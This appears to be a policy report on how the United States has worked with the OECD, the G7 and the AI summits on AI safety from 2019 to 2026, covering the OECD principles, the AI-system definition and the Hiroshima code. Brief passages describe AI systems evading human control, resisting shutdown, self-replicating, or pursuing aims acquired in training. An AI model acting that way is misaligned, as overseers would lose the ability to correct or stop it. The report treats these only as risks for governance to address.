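# The United States in international AI safety cooperation: the G7, the OECD and the AI summits

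## The forums and how the United States takes part in them

Since 2019 the United States has worked with the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and other countries on artificial intelligence (AI) safety through three forums. The oldest is the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a treaty organisation of mostly rich democracies. The second is the G7, an annual meeting of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, in which the EU also takes part. The third is a series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Governments have used these forums to write principles and declarations, get promises from companies, commission a shared scientific report and connect their testing institutes, but not to make binding law on AI.

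Lawyers call the result soft law, meaning texts that governments agree on and that set expectations, but that no court can enforce. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023), a briefing for the US Congress, notes that such texts may still create moral and political reasons to comply, and that governments sometimes use them as a first draft of a binding agreement.

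### How each forum reaches agreement

The OECD is the most formal of the three. It has 38 member countries, a founding convention, a permanent staff and a Council on which every member sits. The Council can take a Decision, which binds every member that did not abstain, or adopt a Recommendation, which is not binding. The background notes to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describe a Recommendation as a political commitment that adhering countries should do their best to carry out. The Council acts by mutual agreement, so the United States could have blocked the AI Recommendation.

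The OECD Recommendation on AI took about a year to write. More than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions and universities met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The OECD's digital policy committee drafted the text from their work and approved it in March, and ministers adopted it on 22 May. Non-members can also adhere to it. The committee must report to the OECD Council at set intervals on how countries are implementing it, which is more follow-up than the G7 or the AI summits require.

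According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the G7 Do?*, the G7 has no charter or secretariat. A different member holds the presidency each year, sets the agenda and hosts the summit. Ministers and the leaders' personal envoys, known as sherpas, settle most of the wording before the leaders arrive. Decisions usually need consensus, according to G7G20 Documents, so a single government can block a sentence or an entire text. In 2025 and 2026, the leaders failed to produce a joint final communiqué and instead issued shorter joint statements on the subjects where they agreed.

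Work in the G7 continues only if the next chair takes it up. Japan started the Hiroshima process on advanced AI in 2023, and Italy and Canada kept parts of it going during their presidencies. The United States takes the chair in 2027 and will then decide how much of the agenda to give to AI safety.

The summit series is even more loosely organised. It has guests rather than members, and each host chooses the theme. Britain chose AI safety, France "action" and India "impact". Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, argue that the informal governance and makeshift secretariat limit the series' long-term effect on policy. They want a durable secretariat and separate technical meetings, so that growing attendance does not crowd out work on the most advanced systems. Hosts have volunteered through 2028. The United Nations now has a newer forum, the Global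 Dialogue on AI Governance, which first opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026 (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026).

The documents that come out of these meetings differ in who stands behind them:

- A leaders' statement carries the agreement of every head of government in the forum, and a communiqué is the long version that closes a summit.
- A ministerial declaration works the same way one level down. The ministers for a single field agree on it, usually with more technical detail and less political weight.
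- A chair's statement is a summary that the presiding country issues in its own name, and it does not bind the others to its wording. Canada closed the 2025 G7 summit with one.

A chair's statement is weak evidence of what the United States accepted. An American refusal stops a joint statement in the G7, but at the AI summits each government decides for itself whether to sign the declaration, so the others can go ahead without the United States.

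### Who acts for the United States

Three parts of the executive branch handle most of the United States' participation in these forums. The State Department conducts the diplomacy and runs the American mission to the OECD. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sets much of the U.S. position on AI. The Commerce Department contributes technical staff through its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the government's model-testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). All three took part in the New Delhi summit of February 2026. Michael Kratsios, the science office's director, led a delegation that included under secretaries from State and Commerce, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

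A newer body, the "Super Intelligence Force" on AI, may become important. President Trump put the director of national intelligence in charge of it in early October 2026, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its visible work so far has been with American companies.

None of the texts from the three forums goes to the Senate. In American law a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators. Presidents also conclude binding executive agreements without that vote, and in fact treaties have made up less than 7 percent of American international agreements since the Second World War era. Non-binding instruments are a separate category again. The President claims the power to make them alone. The Constitution does not state where that power comes from, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on it. (The Senate did approve the OECD's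 founding convention in 1961, but the Council's Recommendations do not come back to it.)

Under a 2022 amendment, the Secretary of State must send Congress the text of any non-binding instrument that could reasonably have a significant effect on foreign policy, or that the leaders of the foreign affairs committees request in writing. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) reviewed the legal grounds that the State Department had published through July 2026. It found that the department had relied solely on the President's constitutional authority over foreign affairs for every non-binding instrument, including a multilateral understanding on military AI. A president can therefore join such an instrument without a vote in Congress, and a successor can drop it without one.

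### Frontier models and the dangers under discussion

Most of the safety work concerns frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A frontier model of 2023 is therefore an ordinary one now. American officials have also begun to define frontier models by what they can do. According to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, an executive order of June 2026 tells agencies to use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which systems count as a "covered frontier model".

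Two kinds of danger recur, misuse and loss of human control. As examples of misuse, G7 digital ministers named malicious cyber activity and the development of chemical, biological and radiological capabilities in the declaration they agreed in Paris on 29 May (G7, 2026). Loss of human control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot correct it or shut it down. Governments have addressed this danger less consistently. President Biden's 2023 order on AI listed evasion of human control, alongside weapons and cyberattacks, among the signs of a dangerous model, but the Paris declaration does not mention it.

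### Why American participation weighs so much

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX) are all American, and so is Nvidia, which designs most of the chips they train on. Their main rivals are Chinese, and China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD. An agreement on frontier models without the United States would leave out the home government of most of the companies that develop them.

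The US government also deals with the developers directly. Like the UK's testing institute, it sees some models before release. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's summary, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the companies that have submitted models to CAISI for security testing. Unlike any ally, the US government can also cut foreigners off from American models. In June 2026 Anthropic closed access to its two most powerful models, saying that the government had demanded that no foreigner use them. Days later the G7 leaders discussed how "trusted partners" might get American models, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026), a Danish report that draws on Reuters.

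The allies have some leverage. The EU has binding rules for general-purpose models sold in its market, and American companies want to sell there. But because these rules depend on a sale, they apply to a model late and give European regulators little power over one that a company keeps for its own use in California.

### Three administrations

The first Trump administration (to January 2021) wanted American leadership in AI and light regulation, and saw no conflict between these goals and international principles. Trump signed an order on AI leadership in February 2019. Three months later the United States backed the OECD's AI principles, and in 2020 it joined the new Global Partnership on AI, a policy body, partly to counterbalance China.

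President Biden tied domestic and international AI work more closely together with executive order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023, the same day the G7 published its voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make companies report training runs above 10^26 computing operations to the Commerce Department and share the results of their safety tests. It also required NIST to write testing guidance and gave the State Department a leading role in building an international framework with allies.

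All of this rested on an executive order by Biden. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which also revoked many of Biden's other measures. The testing work went on after the revocation, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that CAISI's agreements to test models before release continue a process that began under Biden.

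The AI Action Plan of July 2025 set out what would replace the Biden approach. Its three parts cover faster innovation, more infrastructure, and American leadership in diplomacy and security. In the third, the White House complained that too many efforts in international bodies, including the OECD and the G7, had promoted burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct or had come under Chinese influence. The White House also used the plan to direct CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, so it distrusted the forums much more than the testing. Seven months later in New Delhi, Kratsios called for firmly rejecting attempts at global governance of AI.

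Events in 2026 led the administration to move some way back towards safety, on its own terms. In April Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that this caused alarm in Washington. On 2 June Trump issued an order. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes its core as a voluntary framework for working with developers before they release a frontier model widely. The order expressly rules out reading that framework as a basis for compulsory licensing.

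In late September Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, still judged the White House and its allies nearly alone in wanting faster development with no ground rules from governments. That same month Washington and Beijing agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, though Trump played it down, asking "Why would I want to do anything?" On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, which he called "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies had already adopted or promised some of these measures. In December the companies agreed to deadlines, including 31 December for hiring an auditor, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor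 model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

### Timeline, 2019 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 February 2019 | Trump signs an executive order on American leadership in AI |
| 22 May 2019 | The OECD Council adopts its Recommendation on AI |
| June 2019 | G20 leaders in Osaka welcome principles drawn from the OECD text |
| June 2020 | The Global Partnership on AI starts work, with the US as a founding member |
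| 20 January 2021 | Biden takes office |
| May 2023 | G7 leaders begin the Hiroshima process |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs order 14110; the G7 publishes the Hiroshima code |
| 1–2 November 2023 | First AI summit, Bletchley Park |
| 8 November 2023 | The OECD updates its definition of an AI system |
| 3 May 2024 | The OECD revises its Recommendation |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul summit; companies make the Frontier AI Safety Commitments |
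| July 2024 | The Global Partnership on AI joins the OECD's AI work |
| November 2024 | Government testing bodies found an international network in San Francisco |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump returns to office and revokes order 14110 |
| January 2025 | Scientists publish the first full International AI Safety Report |
| February 2025 | The OECD opens the reporting framework for the Hiroshima code |
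| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris summit; the US does not sign the declaration |
| June 2025 | CAISI replaces the US AI Safety Institute |
| July 2025 | The White House publishes the AI Action Plan |
| December 2025 | The network of testing bodies changes its name |
| February 2026 | Second International AI Safety Report; New Delhi summit |
| 29 May 2026 | G7 digital ministers agree a declaration in Paris |
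| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs an order on frontier models and cybersecurity |
| 15–17 June 2026 | G7 leaders meet in Évian and promise closer cooperation on AI |
| 6 July 2026 | The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opens in Geneva |
| September 2026 | The US and China agree on a channel for AI incidents |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump and six companies sign a voluntary accord |
| October 2026 | Trump names Jay Clayton to lead the Super Intelligence Force |
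| 3 December 2026 | The White House publishes the companies' deadlines |

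## The OECD's AI principles and shared definition

In May 2019, OECD ministers adopted the first AI principles agreed between governments. The United States helped write them and has adhered to them under Trump, Biden and Trump again. The principles are short and general. The accompanying definition of an "AI system" has had more legal effect because lawmakers on both sides of the Atlantic copied it.

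### How the Recommendation came about

The OECD began working on AI policy in 2016 and set up its expert group in 2018 under Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister. The group included three American officials: Adam Murray of the State Department, Fiona Alexander of the Commerce Department, and Jim Kurose, who worked for both the National Science Foundation and the White House science office. Kurose helped run the subgroup on the life cycle of AI systems. Microsoft, OpenAI, MIT and Harvard also had people in the group, as did Russia, which is not an OECD member. The experts' paper, *Scoping the OECD AI principles*, gave the OECD a common account of what an AI system is and the stages it goes through, which the drafters used.

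Michael Kratsios, then Trump's technology adviser, presented the American position in Paris. In a speech that LittleSis reproduces, he argued that the OECD works best when it gathers facts and brings different interests together, and that research on hard problems should come before proposals to regulate. Alexander (2019), in *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles*, explained that the United States chose the OECD because its members share democratic values and because the United States could promote a "pro-innovation agenda" there.

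According to an OECD official in National Observer's *Forty-two countries adopt principles for artificial intelligence* (2019), Washington's motive was more defensive. It wanted to keep some control over international agreements on technology and worried that Europe had become the world's rule-setter with its data protection law. Anne Carblanc, who led the OECD's digital policy division, said the Americans had compromised throughout the negotiation.

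The outcome suited an administration that wanted light regulation. The United States Council for International Business, whose members had sat in the expert group, welcomed the principles as "not prescriptive" (USCIB, 2019). Fortune (2019) called them "mostly fluffy stuff" but still thought the United States was better off joining.

Forty-two countries adopted the text, including all 36 OECD members at the time. A month later, leaders at the G20 summit in Osaka welcomed G20 AI Principles drawn from it. The first Trump White House said this extended the principles' reach. It did bring in China, a G20 member, although China did not become an adherent to the OECD text. By May 2024 the OECD (2024) counted 47 adherents, including the EU.

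### The ten principles and the 2024 addition on safety

Five of the principles are for "AI actors", the OECD's term for the organisations and people who play an active part in an AI system's life, including those who deploy or operate it:

1. **Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.** AI should benefit people and the planet.
2. **Rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy.** This covers human oversight and safeguards against misuse.
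3. **Transparency and explainability.** People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and those it harms should get enough information to challenge its output.
4. **Robustness, security and safety.** Systems should work properly in normal use, foreseeable misuse and adverse conditions, without unreasonable risk.
5. **Accountability.** AI actors should keep data and decisions traceable and manage risks in every phase of a system's life.

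The other five are recommendations to governments. Governments should invest in AI research; build up the data, computing power and networks that AI needs; adopt policies that let developers test systems under controlled conditions and that make different countries' rules compatible; prepare workers for change; and cooperate internationally, including on technical standards and comparable statistics.

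In May 2024 the OECD added human control to its safety principle, saying there should be mechanisms to override, repair or safely take out of service a system that risks causing undue harm or shows "undesired behaviour". In a report to its Council the month before, the OECD (2024) explained that governments were discussing the risk of humans losing control over AI, which had been a key topic at Bletchley Park. Discussions at the first AI summit thus led the OECD, an older and more formal forum, to change its principles within six months. The revision also covered security risks alongside safety risks and asked for safeguards against both deliberate and accidental misuse.

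The point on control is a weak instruction because the mechanisms should exist "as appropriate", and the OECD does not specify who must provide them or how to check that they work. Control also depends on who holds the system, since a developer can switch off a model on its own servers but cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. One adherent told the OECD that more work might be needed to assess how well the principles address the risks of frontier systems.

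The OECD's digital policy committee must next report on all this by 2029 and at least every ten years after that, which is slow given that the leading AI models change every few months.

### What counts as an AI system

The OECD Council revised the definition of an AI system on 8 November 2023. The table shows how each element of the definition applies to a chatbot and to a spreadsheet formula that adds 20 percent tax to a price.

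| Element | Chatbot | Spreadsheet formula |
|---|---|---|
| "a machine-based system" | Yes | Yes |
| "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Both: written instructions, and aims the model picked up in training | Explicit: work out the price with tax |
| "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Yes: the model works out a reply that nobody wrote beforehand | No: a person fixed the rule and the software only calculates |
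| "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Content, and often recommendations | A number, which someone may use in a decision |
| "that can influence physical or virtual environments" | Yes: people act on the replies, and some chatbots operate other software | Yes: the customer pays the new price |
| Varying "levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" | Some of each, depending on the product | None |

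The formula meets most of the conditions in the table but not the one for inference, so inference is mainly what separates AI from ordinary software. The last row describes how AI systems differ from one another and is not a condition for being one.

A sales forecast in the same spreadsheet is harder to classify. The software derives the slope of a trend line from past figures, which is simple inference, and the definition sets no minimum complexity that would exclude it. The definition also does not separate dangerous systems from harmless ones, so a recipe chatbot and a frontier model both qualify. The OECD (2024) explains in its explanatory memorandum that the definition is meant only to state what counts as an AI system under the Recommendation. A law that uses it therefore needs another test for risk, such as the EU's list of high-risk uses or the computing threshold in Biden's order.

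Most of the 2023 changes updated the definition for generative AI. The OECD added "content" to the outputs, made clear that input can come from people or machines, and recognised that some systems keep changing after release. The mention of implicit objectives matters most for safety. A language model trained on examples and feedback can end up pursuing aims that nobody wrote down, and the revised definition still counts it as an AI system.

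### Where the wording went

The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both adopted the revised definition. The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, copied it almost word for word into its convention, a human rights treaty that the Biden administration signed in September 2024. The EU made autonomy a requirement of the definition, so a system must operate with at least some independence from people for the Act to apply to it.

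The OECD and EU definitions are similar partly because the two bodies were working towards the same wording. According to Digital Watch's *OECD’s updated AI definition paves the way for EU’s comprehensive AI regulation*, the OECD revised its definition expecting the EU to use it. European lawmakers were then in the last weeks of negotiating the AI Act.

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 defined AI largely in the OECD's 2019 words, as a machine-based system that pursues "human-defined objectives". Biden's 2023 order on AI used the same definition. The difference between this definition and the OECD's newer wording rarely matters for an ordinary product, but it could matter for a model that acts on an aim it acquired in training. The newer wording easily covers such a model, whereas "human-defined" is an awkward description of its aim.

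The OECD and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have drawn on each other's work. NIST used the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for companies. NIST also described the life cycle of an AI system more simply than the OECD had in 2019, and the OECD adopted the simpler form in 2024.

A long-standing objection to the principles is that they are too general to change what anyone does, and some of the governments that adhere to them agree. In the survey for the OECD's 2024 report, some adherents said they struggled to turn such high-level principles into practical measures, and several said the principles might not be enough to deal with AI risks without regulation. In Digital Watch's *Open Forum #58 Collaborating for Trustworthy AI* (2025), a Costa Rican official explained that the country had asked for a toolkit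 because many developing countries lacked the means to turn the principles into policy.

The OECD's evidence on the other side is mostly a count of policies. By January 2024 adherents and the EU had reported 850 AI policy initiatives, and 41 adherents had a national AI strategy. Israel and the UK had written principles that reflect the OECD's, and Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye had based their strategies on the OECD principles. But governments report these policies themselves, and most rich countries would probably have written an AI strategy by 2024 without the principles. Some of the survey data was also thin, with only seven respondents ranking the risks of generative AI.

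So far the OECD has shown that it can get governments to use the same words for AI, which saves companies and regulators some trouble. There is much less evidence that its principles have changed how developers behave. A definition settles which systems a law covers, but European legislators wrote the duties and fines in the AI Act. The OECD describes such laws as making its principles binding, and it has a precedent in its 1980 privacy guidelines, which the EU drew on for its data protection law, though that took more than three decades.

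### The Global Partnership on AI

In 2018 France and Canada proposed an international panel of AI experts, modelled on the UN's climate panel. It became the Global Partnership on AI, and for about two years the United States was the only G7 member that would not join. The Trump administration argued that too much attention to regulation would hold back American innovation. According to The Next Web's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China’s influence* (2020), White House officials feared for American technology companies, although the Partnership would have no power to regulate them.

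The administration changed its mind in May 2020, when the United States was chairing the G7. Inquirer Technology's *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China* (2020) reports Kratsios's explanation that American negotiators had spent a year narrowing the Partnership's scope and had insisted that it would neither set standards nor make policy. Kratsios also wanted democracies to set shared principles to counter China, whose companies were trying to shape UN standards for facial recognition. France's digital minister had already made the China argument to Washington without success, which suggests that the narrower scope mattered at least as much. Kay Mathiesen, a specialist in computer ethics at Northeastern University, pointed out that if the United States stayed out, American companies might have to follow whatever rules the rest of the G7 developed.

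The Partnership then ran research and pilot projects alongside the OECD's AI work, with many of the same member countries. In July 2024 its members merged it with that work. The merged body kept the Partnership's name, and countries outside the OECD, such as India, kept their seats on equal terms. In the G7 (2026) declaration from Paris, digital ministers credited the OECD with supporting company reports on the Hiroshima code "through the Global Partnership on AI". The Partnership has thus become a channel for the OECD's regular work on AI. The merger also tied it more closely to an organisation that sets standards and makes policy, which Kratsios had negotiated to avoid. However, only the OECD Council can adopt a Recommendation.

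The OECD's Working Party on AI Governance now does the detailed work. It is made up mainly of national officials responsible for AI policy. Business, trade unions, civil society and internet engineers also take part, according to the OECD.

### Incidents and guidance for companies

To learn from AI failures, governments need to count them the same way. In 2024 the OECD defined an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, human rights or other legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an AI hazard. For example, a wrong dose recommended by a hospital's AI system is a hazard if a nurse catches it and an incident if the patient takes the dose and falls ill.

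The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor tracks incidents reported in the international press. The OECD chose news reports as a starting point because companies and governments do not disclose many incidents. But a rise in the count may reflect more harm or just more journalism, and a failure inside a laboratory appears only if someone talks to a reporter. In February 2025 the OECD published a voluntary common framework for reporting incidents, meant to make national systems compatible. The 2026 copy of the Recommendation still has no provision asking anyone to report an incident.

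The OECD's committees for digital policy and for investment approved the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* on 26 January 2026 (OECD, 2026), and it was released on 19 February at the New Delhi summit. Due diligence here means that a company looks for harm its business might cause, acts to prevent or reduce it, and checks whether that worked. The guidance is meant for companies that develop, invest in or use AI.

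In *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, Petterson describes the guidance as helping companies carry out both the AI principles and the OECD's older guidelines for multinational companies. The link to the older guidelines could give the guidance slightly more force than the AI principles have alone, because governments that follow those guidelines keep national contact points, offices that hear complaints about companies. A contact point can mediate and publish its findings, but it cannot fine anyone.

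In *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), Australia's contact point (AusNCP) calls the OECD's guidance the most comprehensive available on managing AI risk. It also announced an online tool, planned for mid-2026, that would compare the guidance with national frameworks. OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups that had lobbied for a stronger text, was disappointed that the guidance leaves out many human and environmental risks, but still finds it useful. It is too early for evidence that companies have changed their practice.

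### American reviews of international organisations

OECD committees normally work by consensus, so the guidance also shows that the second Trump administration was letting the OECD's AI work go ahead in January 2026. This had not been certain. In February 2025 Trump had ordered a review of every international organisation the United States belonged to, and on 7 January 2026 he directed the government to leave 66 of them, including 31 UN bodies, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026).

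The OECD was not on the list, and it still names the United States as a member in its 2026 legal text. In May 2026, American officials and the rest of the G7 praised the OECD's support for company reporting and gave it more work, including a tool to help small firms judge whether they are ready for AI. There is no sign that the review has slowed the OECD's work on AI.

The administration disagrees with parts of the OECD principles it adheres to. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework. The OECD principles still cover misinformation, inequality and environmental sustainability, and since 2024 they have addressed misinformation and sustainability more explicitly. Washington has tolerated the mismatch, presumably because the principles impose no specific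 obligations. It took a harder line on the OECD's minimum tax for multinational companies, where substantial sums were at stake, and obtained an exemption. IDDRI, a French policy institute, cites this as a case of the United States staying in an organisation on its own terms.

American membership is not entirely safe either. In January, Karsu's *United States Announces Withdrawal from 66 International Organizations* noted that reviews of further bodies were continuing. In June, an opinion article in RealClearWorld, *The U.S. Drops the Ball at the ILO* (2026), complained that the process was slow and opaque. In late September, the United States gave notice that it was leaving the Council of Europe's anti-corruption group, which it had belonged to since 2000. Only Russia and Belarus had left before, according to Lee's *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel in latest shift away from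 global groups* (2026).

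## How the G7 wrote the Hiroshima code of conduct

The Hiroshima code is a list of eleven actions that the G7 asks developers of advanced AI to take, from testing models before release to protecting personal data. The governments wrote it between May and October 2023, while Japan held the presidency. Most of the list is based on promises that the Biden White House obtained from American companies that July, and some phrases are almost unchanged.

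### From the Hiroshima summit to the December framework

In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's public release, the G7's digital ministers met in Japan and called for "risk-based" regulation, meaning rules that get stricter as the possible harm grows. On 19 May the leaders, meeting in Hiroshima, told ministers to set up a working group on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The group had until the end of the year to discuss matters such as intellectual property and disinformation, according to Virgin Radio Dubai's *G7 calls for adoption of international technical standards for AI*. Global Government Forum's *G7 leaders ‘take stock’ of AI amid calls for shared governance standards* reported that the leaders had already accepted that members might take different routes to trustworthy AI.

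Japan planned to show the ministers a draft code in September and send the leaders a final report in November or December, according to *Japan's plan for the G7 AI Hiroshima Process*, a briefing by the consultancy Access Partnership. Meanwhile, the OECD surveyed the members and wrote a background report on the opportunities and risks of generative AI. On 7 September the ministers announced plans for a set of guiding principles and a code, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *G7 action plan for promoting global interoperability between tools for trustworthy AI*. This fell slightly short of Japan's goal of having a draft code that month.

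The G7 released draft principles on 13 October, and the European Commission gave the public until 20 October to comment, according to the law firm Covington. The ministers had approved the draft before the consultation opened, so outsiders had little chance to change much in a week. The members reached final agreement on the code while Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, was visiting Washington and New York to coordinate AI policy with the Americans, according to government sources cited in Table.Media's *G7 agree on code of conduct for AI* (2023).

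On 30 October the leaders welcomed the principles and the code together. In their statement, they called on developers to commit to the code and gave ministers until the end of the year to finish a wider policy framework (G7, 2023).

The digital ministers endorsed the framework on 1 December, and a leaders' statement followed on 6 December. CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes its four parts:

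- the OECD's background report
- twelve guiding principles for everyone who develops, provides or uses advanced AI
- the code of conduct, which turns eleven of the principles into more detailed instructions for developers
- joint projects, for instance on labelling AI-generated content

The principle without a counterpart in the code asks people to use advanced AI responsibly, which is mostly a matter for users.

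### The draft from the US-EU Trade and Technology Council

The first proposal for a code with American backing came from outside the G7. Since 2021 American cabinet secretaries and European commissioners had met in the Trade and Technology Council to coordinate policy. The council had already worked on AI, mostly on technical matters. The White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2023), from a meeting in Luleå, Sweden, on 31 May, lists three expert groups, on terminology, on standards and tools, and on measuring risks. The groups had produced a list of 65 AI terms, with American and European interpretations and some shared definitions. In January the two sides had also signed an arrangement for joint AI research in five fields, including weather forecasting and health.

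Hendrix (2023), in *A Recap of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council Meeting*, interviewed Mark Scott, a Politico journalist who had been in Luleå and had spoken to Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's digital chief. Scott said the Commission had written a two-page note on a voluntary code, which Vestager gave to the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, over lunch. Nobody knew then whether the Commerce Department and the White House would agree to it.

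The two sides sounded more certain in public. Vestager promised a draft "within weeks" and hoped that Canada, the UK, Japan and India would join, according to The Times of Israel's *EU, US prepare common code of conduct on artificial intelligence*. The code would cover topics like risk audits and transparency, and the United States and the EU would jointly propose it to the G7 leaders (Inside Privacy's *EU and US Lawmakers Agree to Draft AI Code of Conduct*).

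No separate transatlantic code appeared. The work moved to the G7, and it is unclear how much of the Commission's note the G7 used. The Council's main contribution was probably to commit the United States, early and publicly, to some kind of international code.

### The White House commitments

The other American input, which is much easier to trace, was the set of eight voluntary commitments that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made at the White House on 21 July 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the companies that joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability.

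The commitments were narrower than the publicity suggested. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limited promises about particular models to generative models more powerful overall than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The companies intended to keep the promises until regulation on the same issues came into force, and the White House called the commitments a first step towards binding obligations.

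The administration intended from the start to take the commitments abroad. In the same document, it promised to work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". It had already consulted 20 governments, including every other G7 member, according to a White House fact sheet that News Photos Features reprinted. It wanted the commitments to support Japan's work in the G7.

The table lists the actions in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* next to the commitments they most resemble.

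| Action in the Hiroshima code | Matching White House commitment | What the G7 added |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life | 1. Internal and external red-teaming | More risks, tests at several stages, records that make decisions traceable |
| 2. Deal with vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release | 4. Rewards for outsiders who find flaws | Monitoring by the developer, records of incidents |
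| 3. Report publicly on capabilities, limits and proper uses | 6. Public reports on the same subjects | Risks to human rights, a duty to keep reports up to date |
| 4. Share information and report incidents | 2. Information sharing with companies and governments | Incident reports, protection for intellectual property |
| 5. Adopt and disclose policies for governance and risk management | None | The whole action, including staff training and privacy policies |
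| 6. Invest in security controls | 3. Cybersecurity and protection against insiders | Physical security; cover for algorithms, servers and datasets |
| 7. Help users identify AI-generated content | 5. Watermarks or records of origin for audio and images | Other kinds of content, notices that a user is dealing with AI |
| 8. Prioritise research on risks | 7. Research on bias, privacy and other societal risks | Disinformation, intellectual property, environmental effects |
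| 9. Build AI for the world's greatest challenges | 8. The same, with cancer and climate as examples | A link to the UN's development goals |
| 10. Help develop and adopt international technical standards | None of its own, though 2 and 5 mention standards | A separate action on standards |
| 11. Manage data quality and protect personal data and intellectual property | None of its own, though 7 mentions privacy | Safeguards for training data and copyright |

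Each of the eight commitments has one clear counterpart in the code, and the G7 added three actions. The code also repeats some of the commitments' wording. Both documents recommend that developers guard against insiders with "protections provided for their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets", and both suggest "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for people who report flaws. In places the drafters left in the phrase "organizations commit to", which made sense in a list of promises by companies but is odd in a text that governments wrote and no company had signed.

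*U.S. Leads Global Efforts in AI Governance and Trust*, an American account, says the United States "internationalized and expanded" the July commitments through the G7, resulting in the code. Inflection, which had made those commitments, also wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the code built on them. The texts of the commitments and the code support this claim, though both sources had reason to make it. Other governments may still have shaped the commitments, since the United States consulted those governments before publishing them.

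This origin made the code easy for the leading American developers to accept, because they had already promised most of what was in it. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) reproduces Anthropic's November 2023 announcement that the code would inform its practices "alongside the White House Commitments". Such support is weak evidence that the code changed anything at these companies. The G7 could expect more change from the three new actions. It could also expect more from developers who had not made the White House commitments, because it addressed the code to universities, public bodies and companies anywhere.

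### The first action and its seven risks

Action 1 is the longest and the closest to what people usually mean by AI safety. Under it, a company training a new model should test the model in a secure environment at several points, above all before release. It should use its own staff and independent outsiders, and combine several methods. These include red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system do something harmful. If they succeed, the company should fix the problem or reduce the danger. It should also keep records of its datasets, processes and decisions, so that people can trace the source of a fault.

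The G7 lists seven kinds of risk for these tests:

- **Weapons.** The model might make it easier to develop, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, including for groups that are not states.
- **Cyberattacks.** It might help someone find and exploit software flaws. The G7 notes that the same ability can be useful for defence.
- **Health and safety.** Through its links to other tools, the model might control physical systems or interfere with critical infrastructure.
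- **Self-replication.** It might copy itself or train other models.
- **Harm to individuals and society.** Examples are discrimination and breaches of privacy law.
- **Threats to democratic values and human rights.** The main example is disinformation.
- **Chain reactions.** A single event might set off effects that reach a whole city, field of activity or community.

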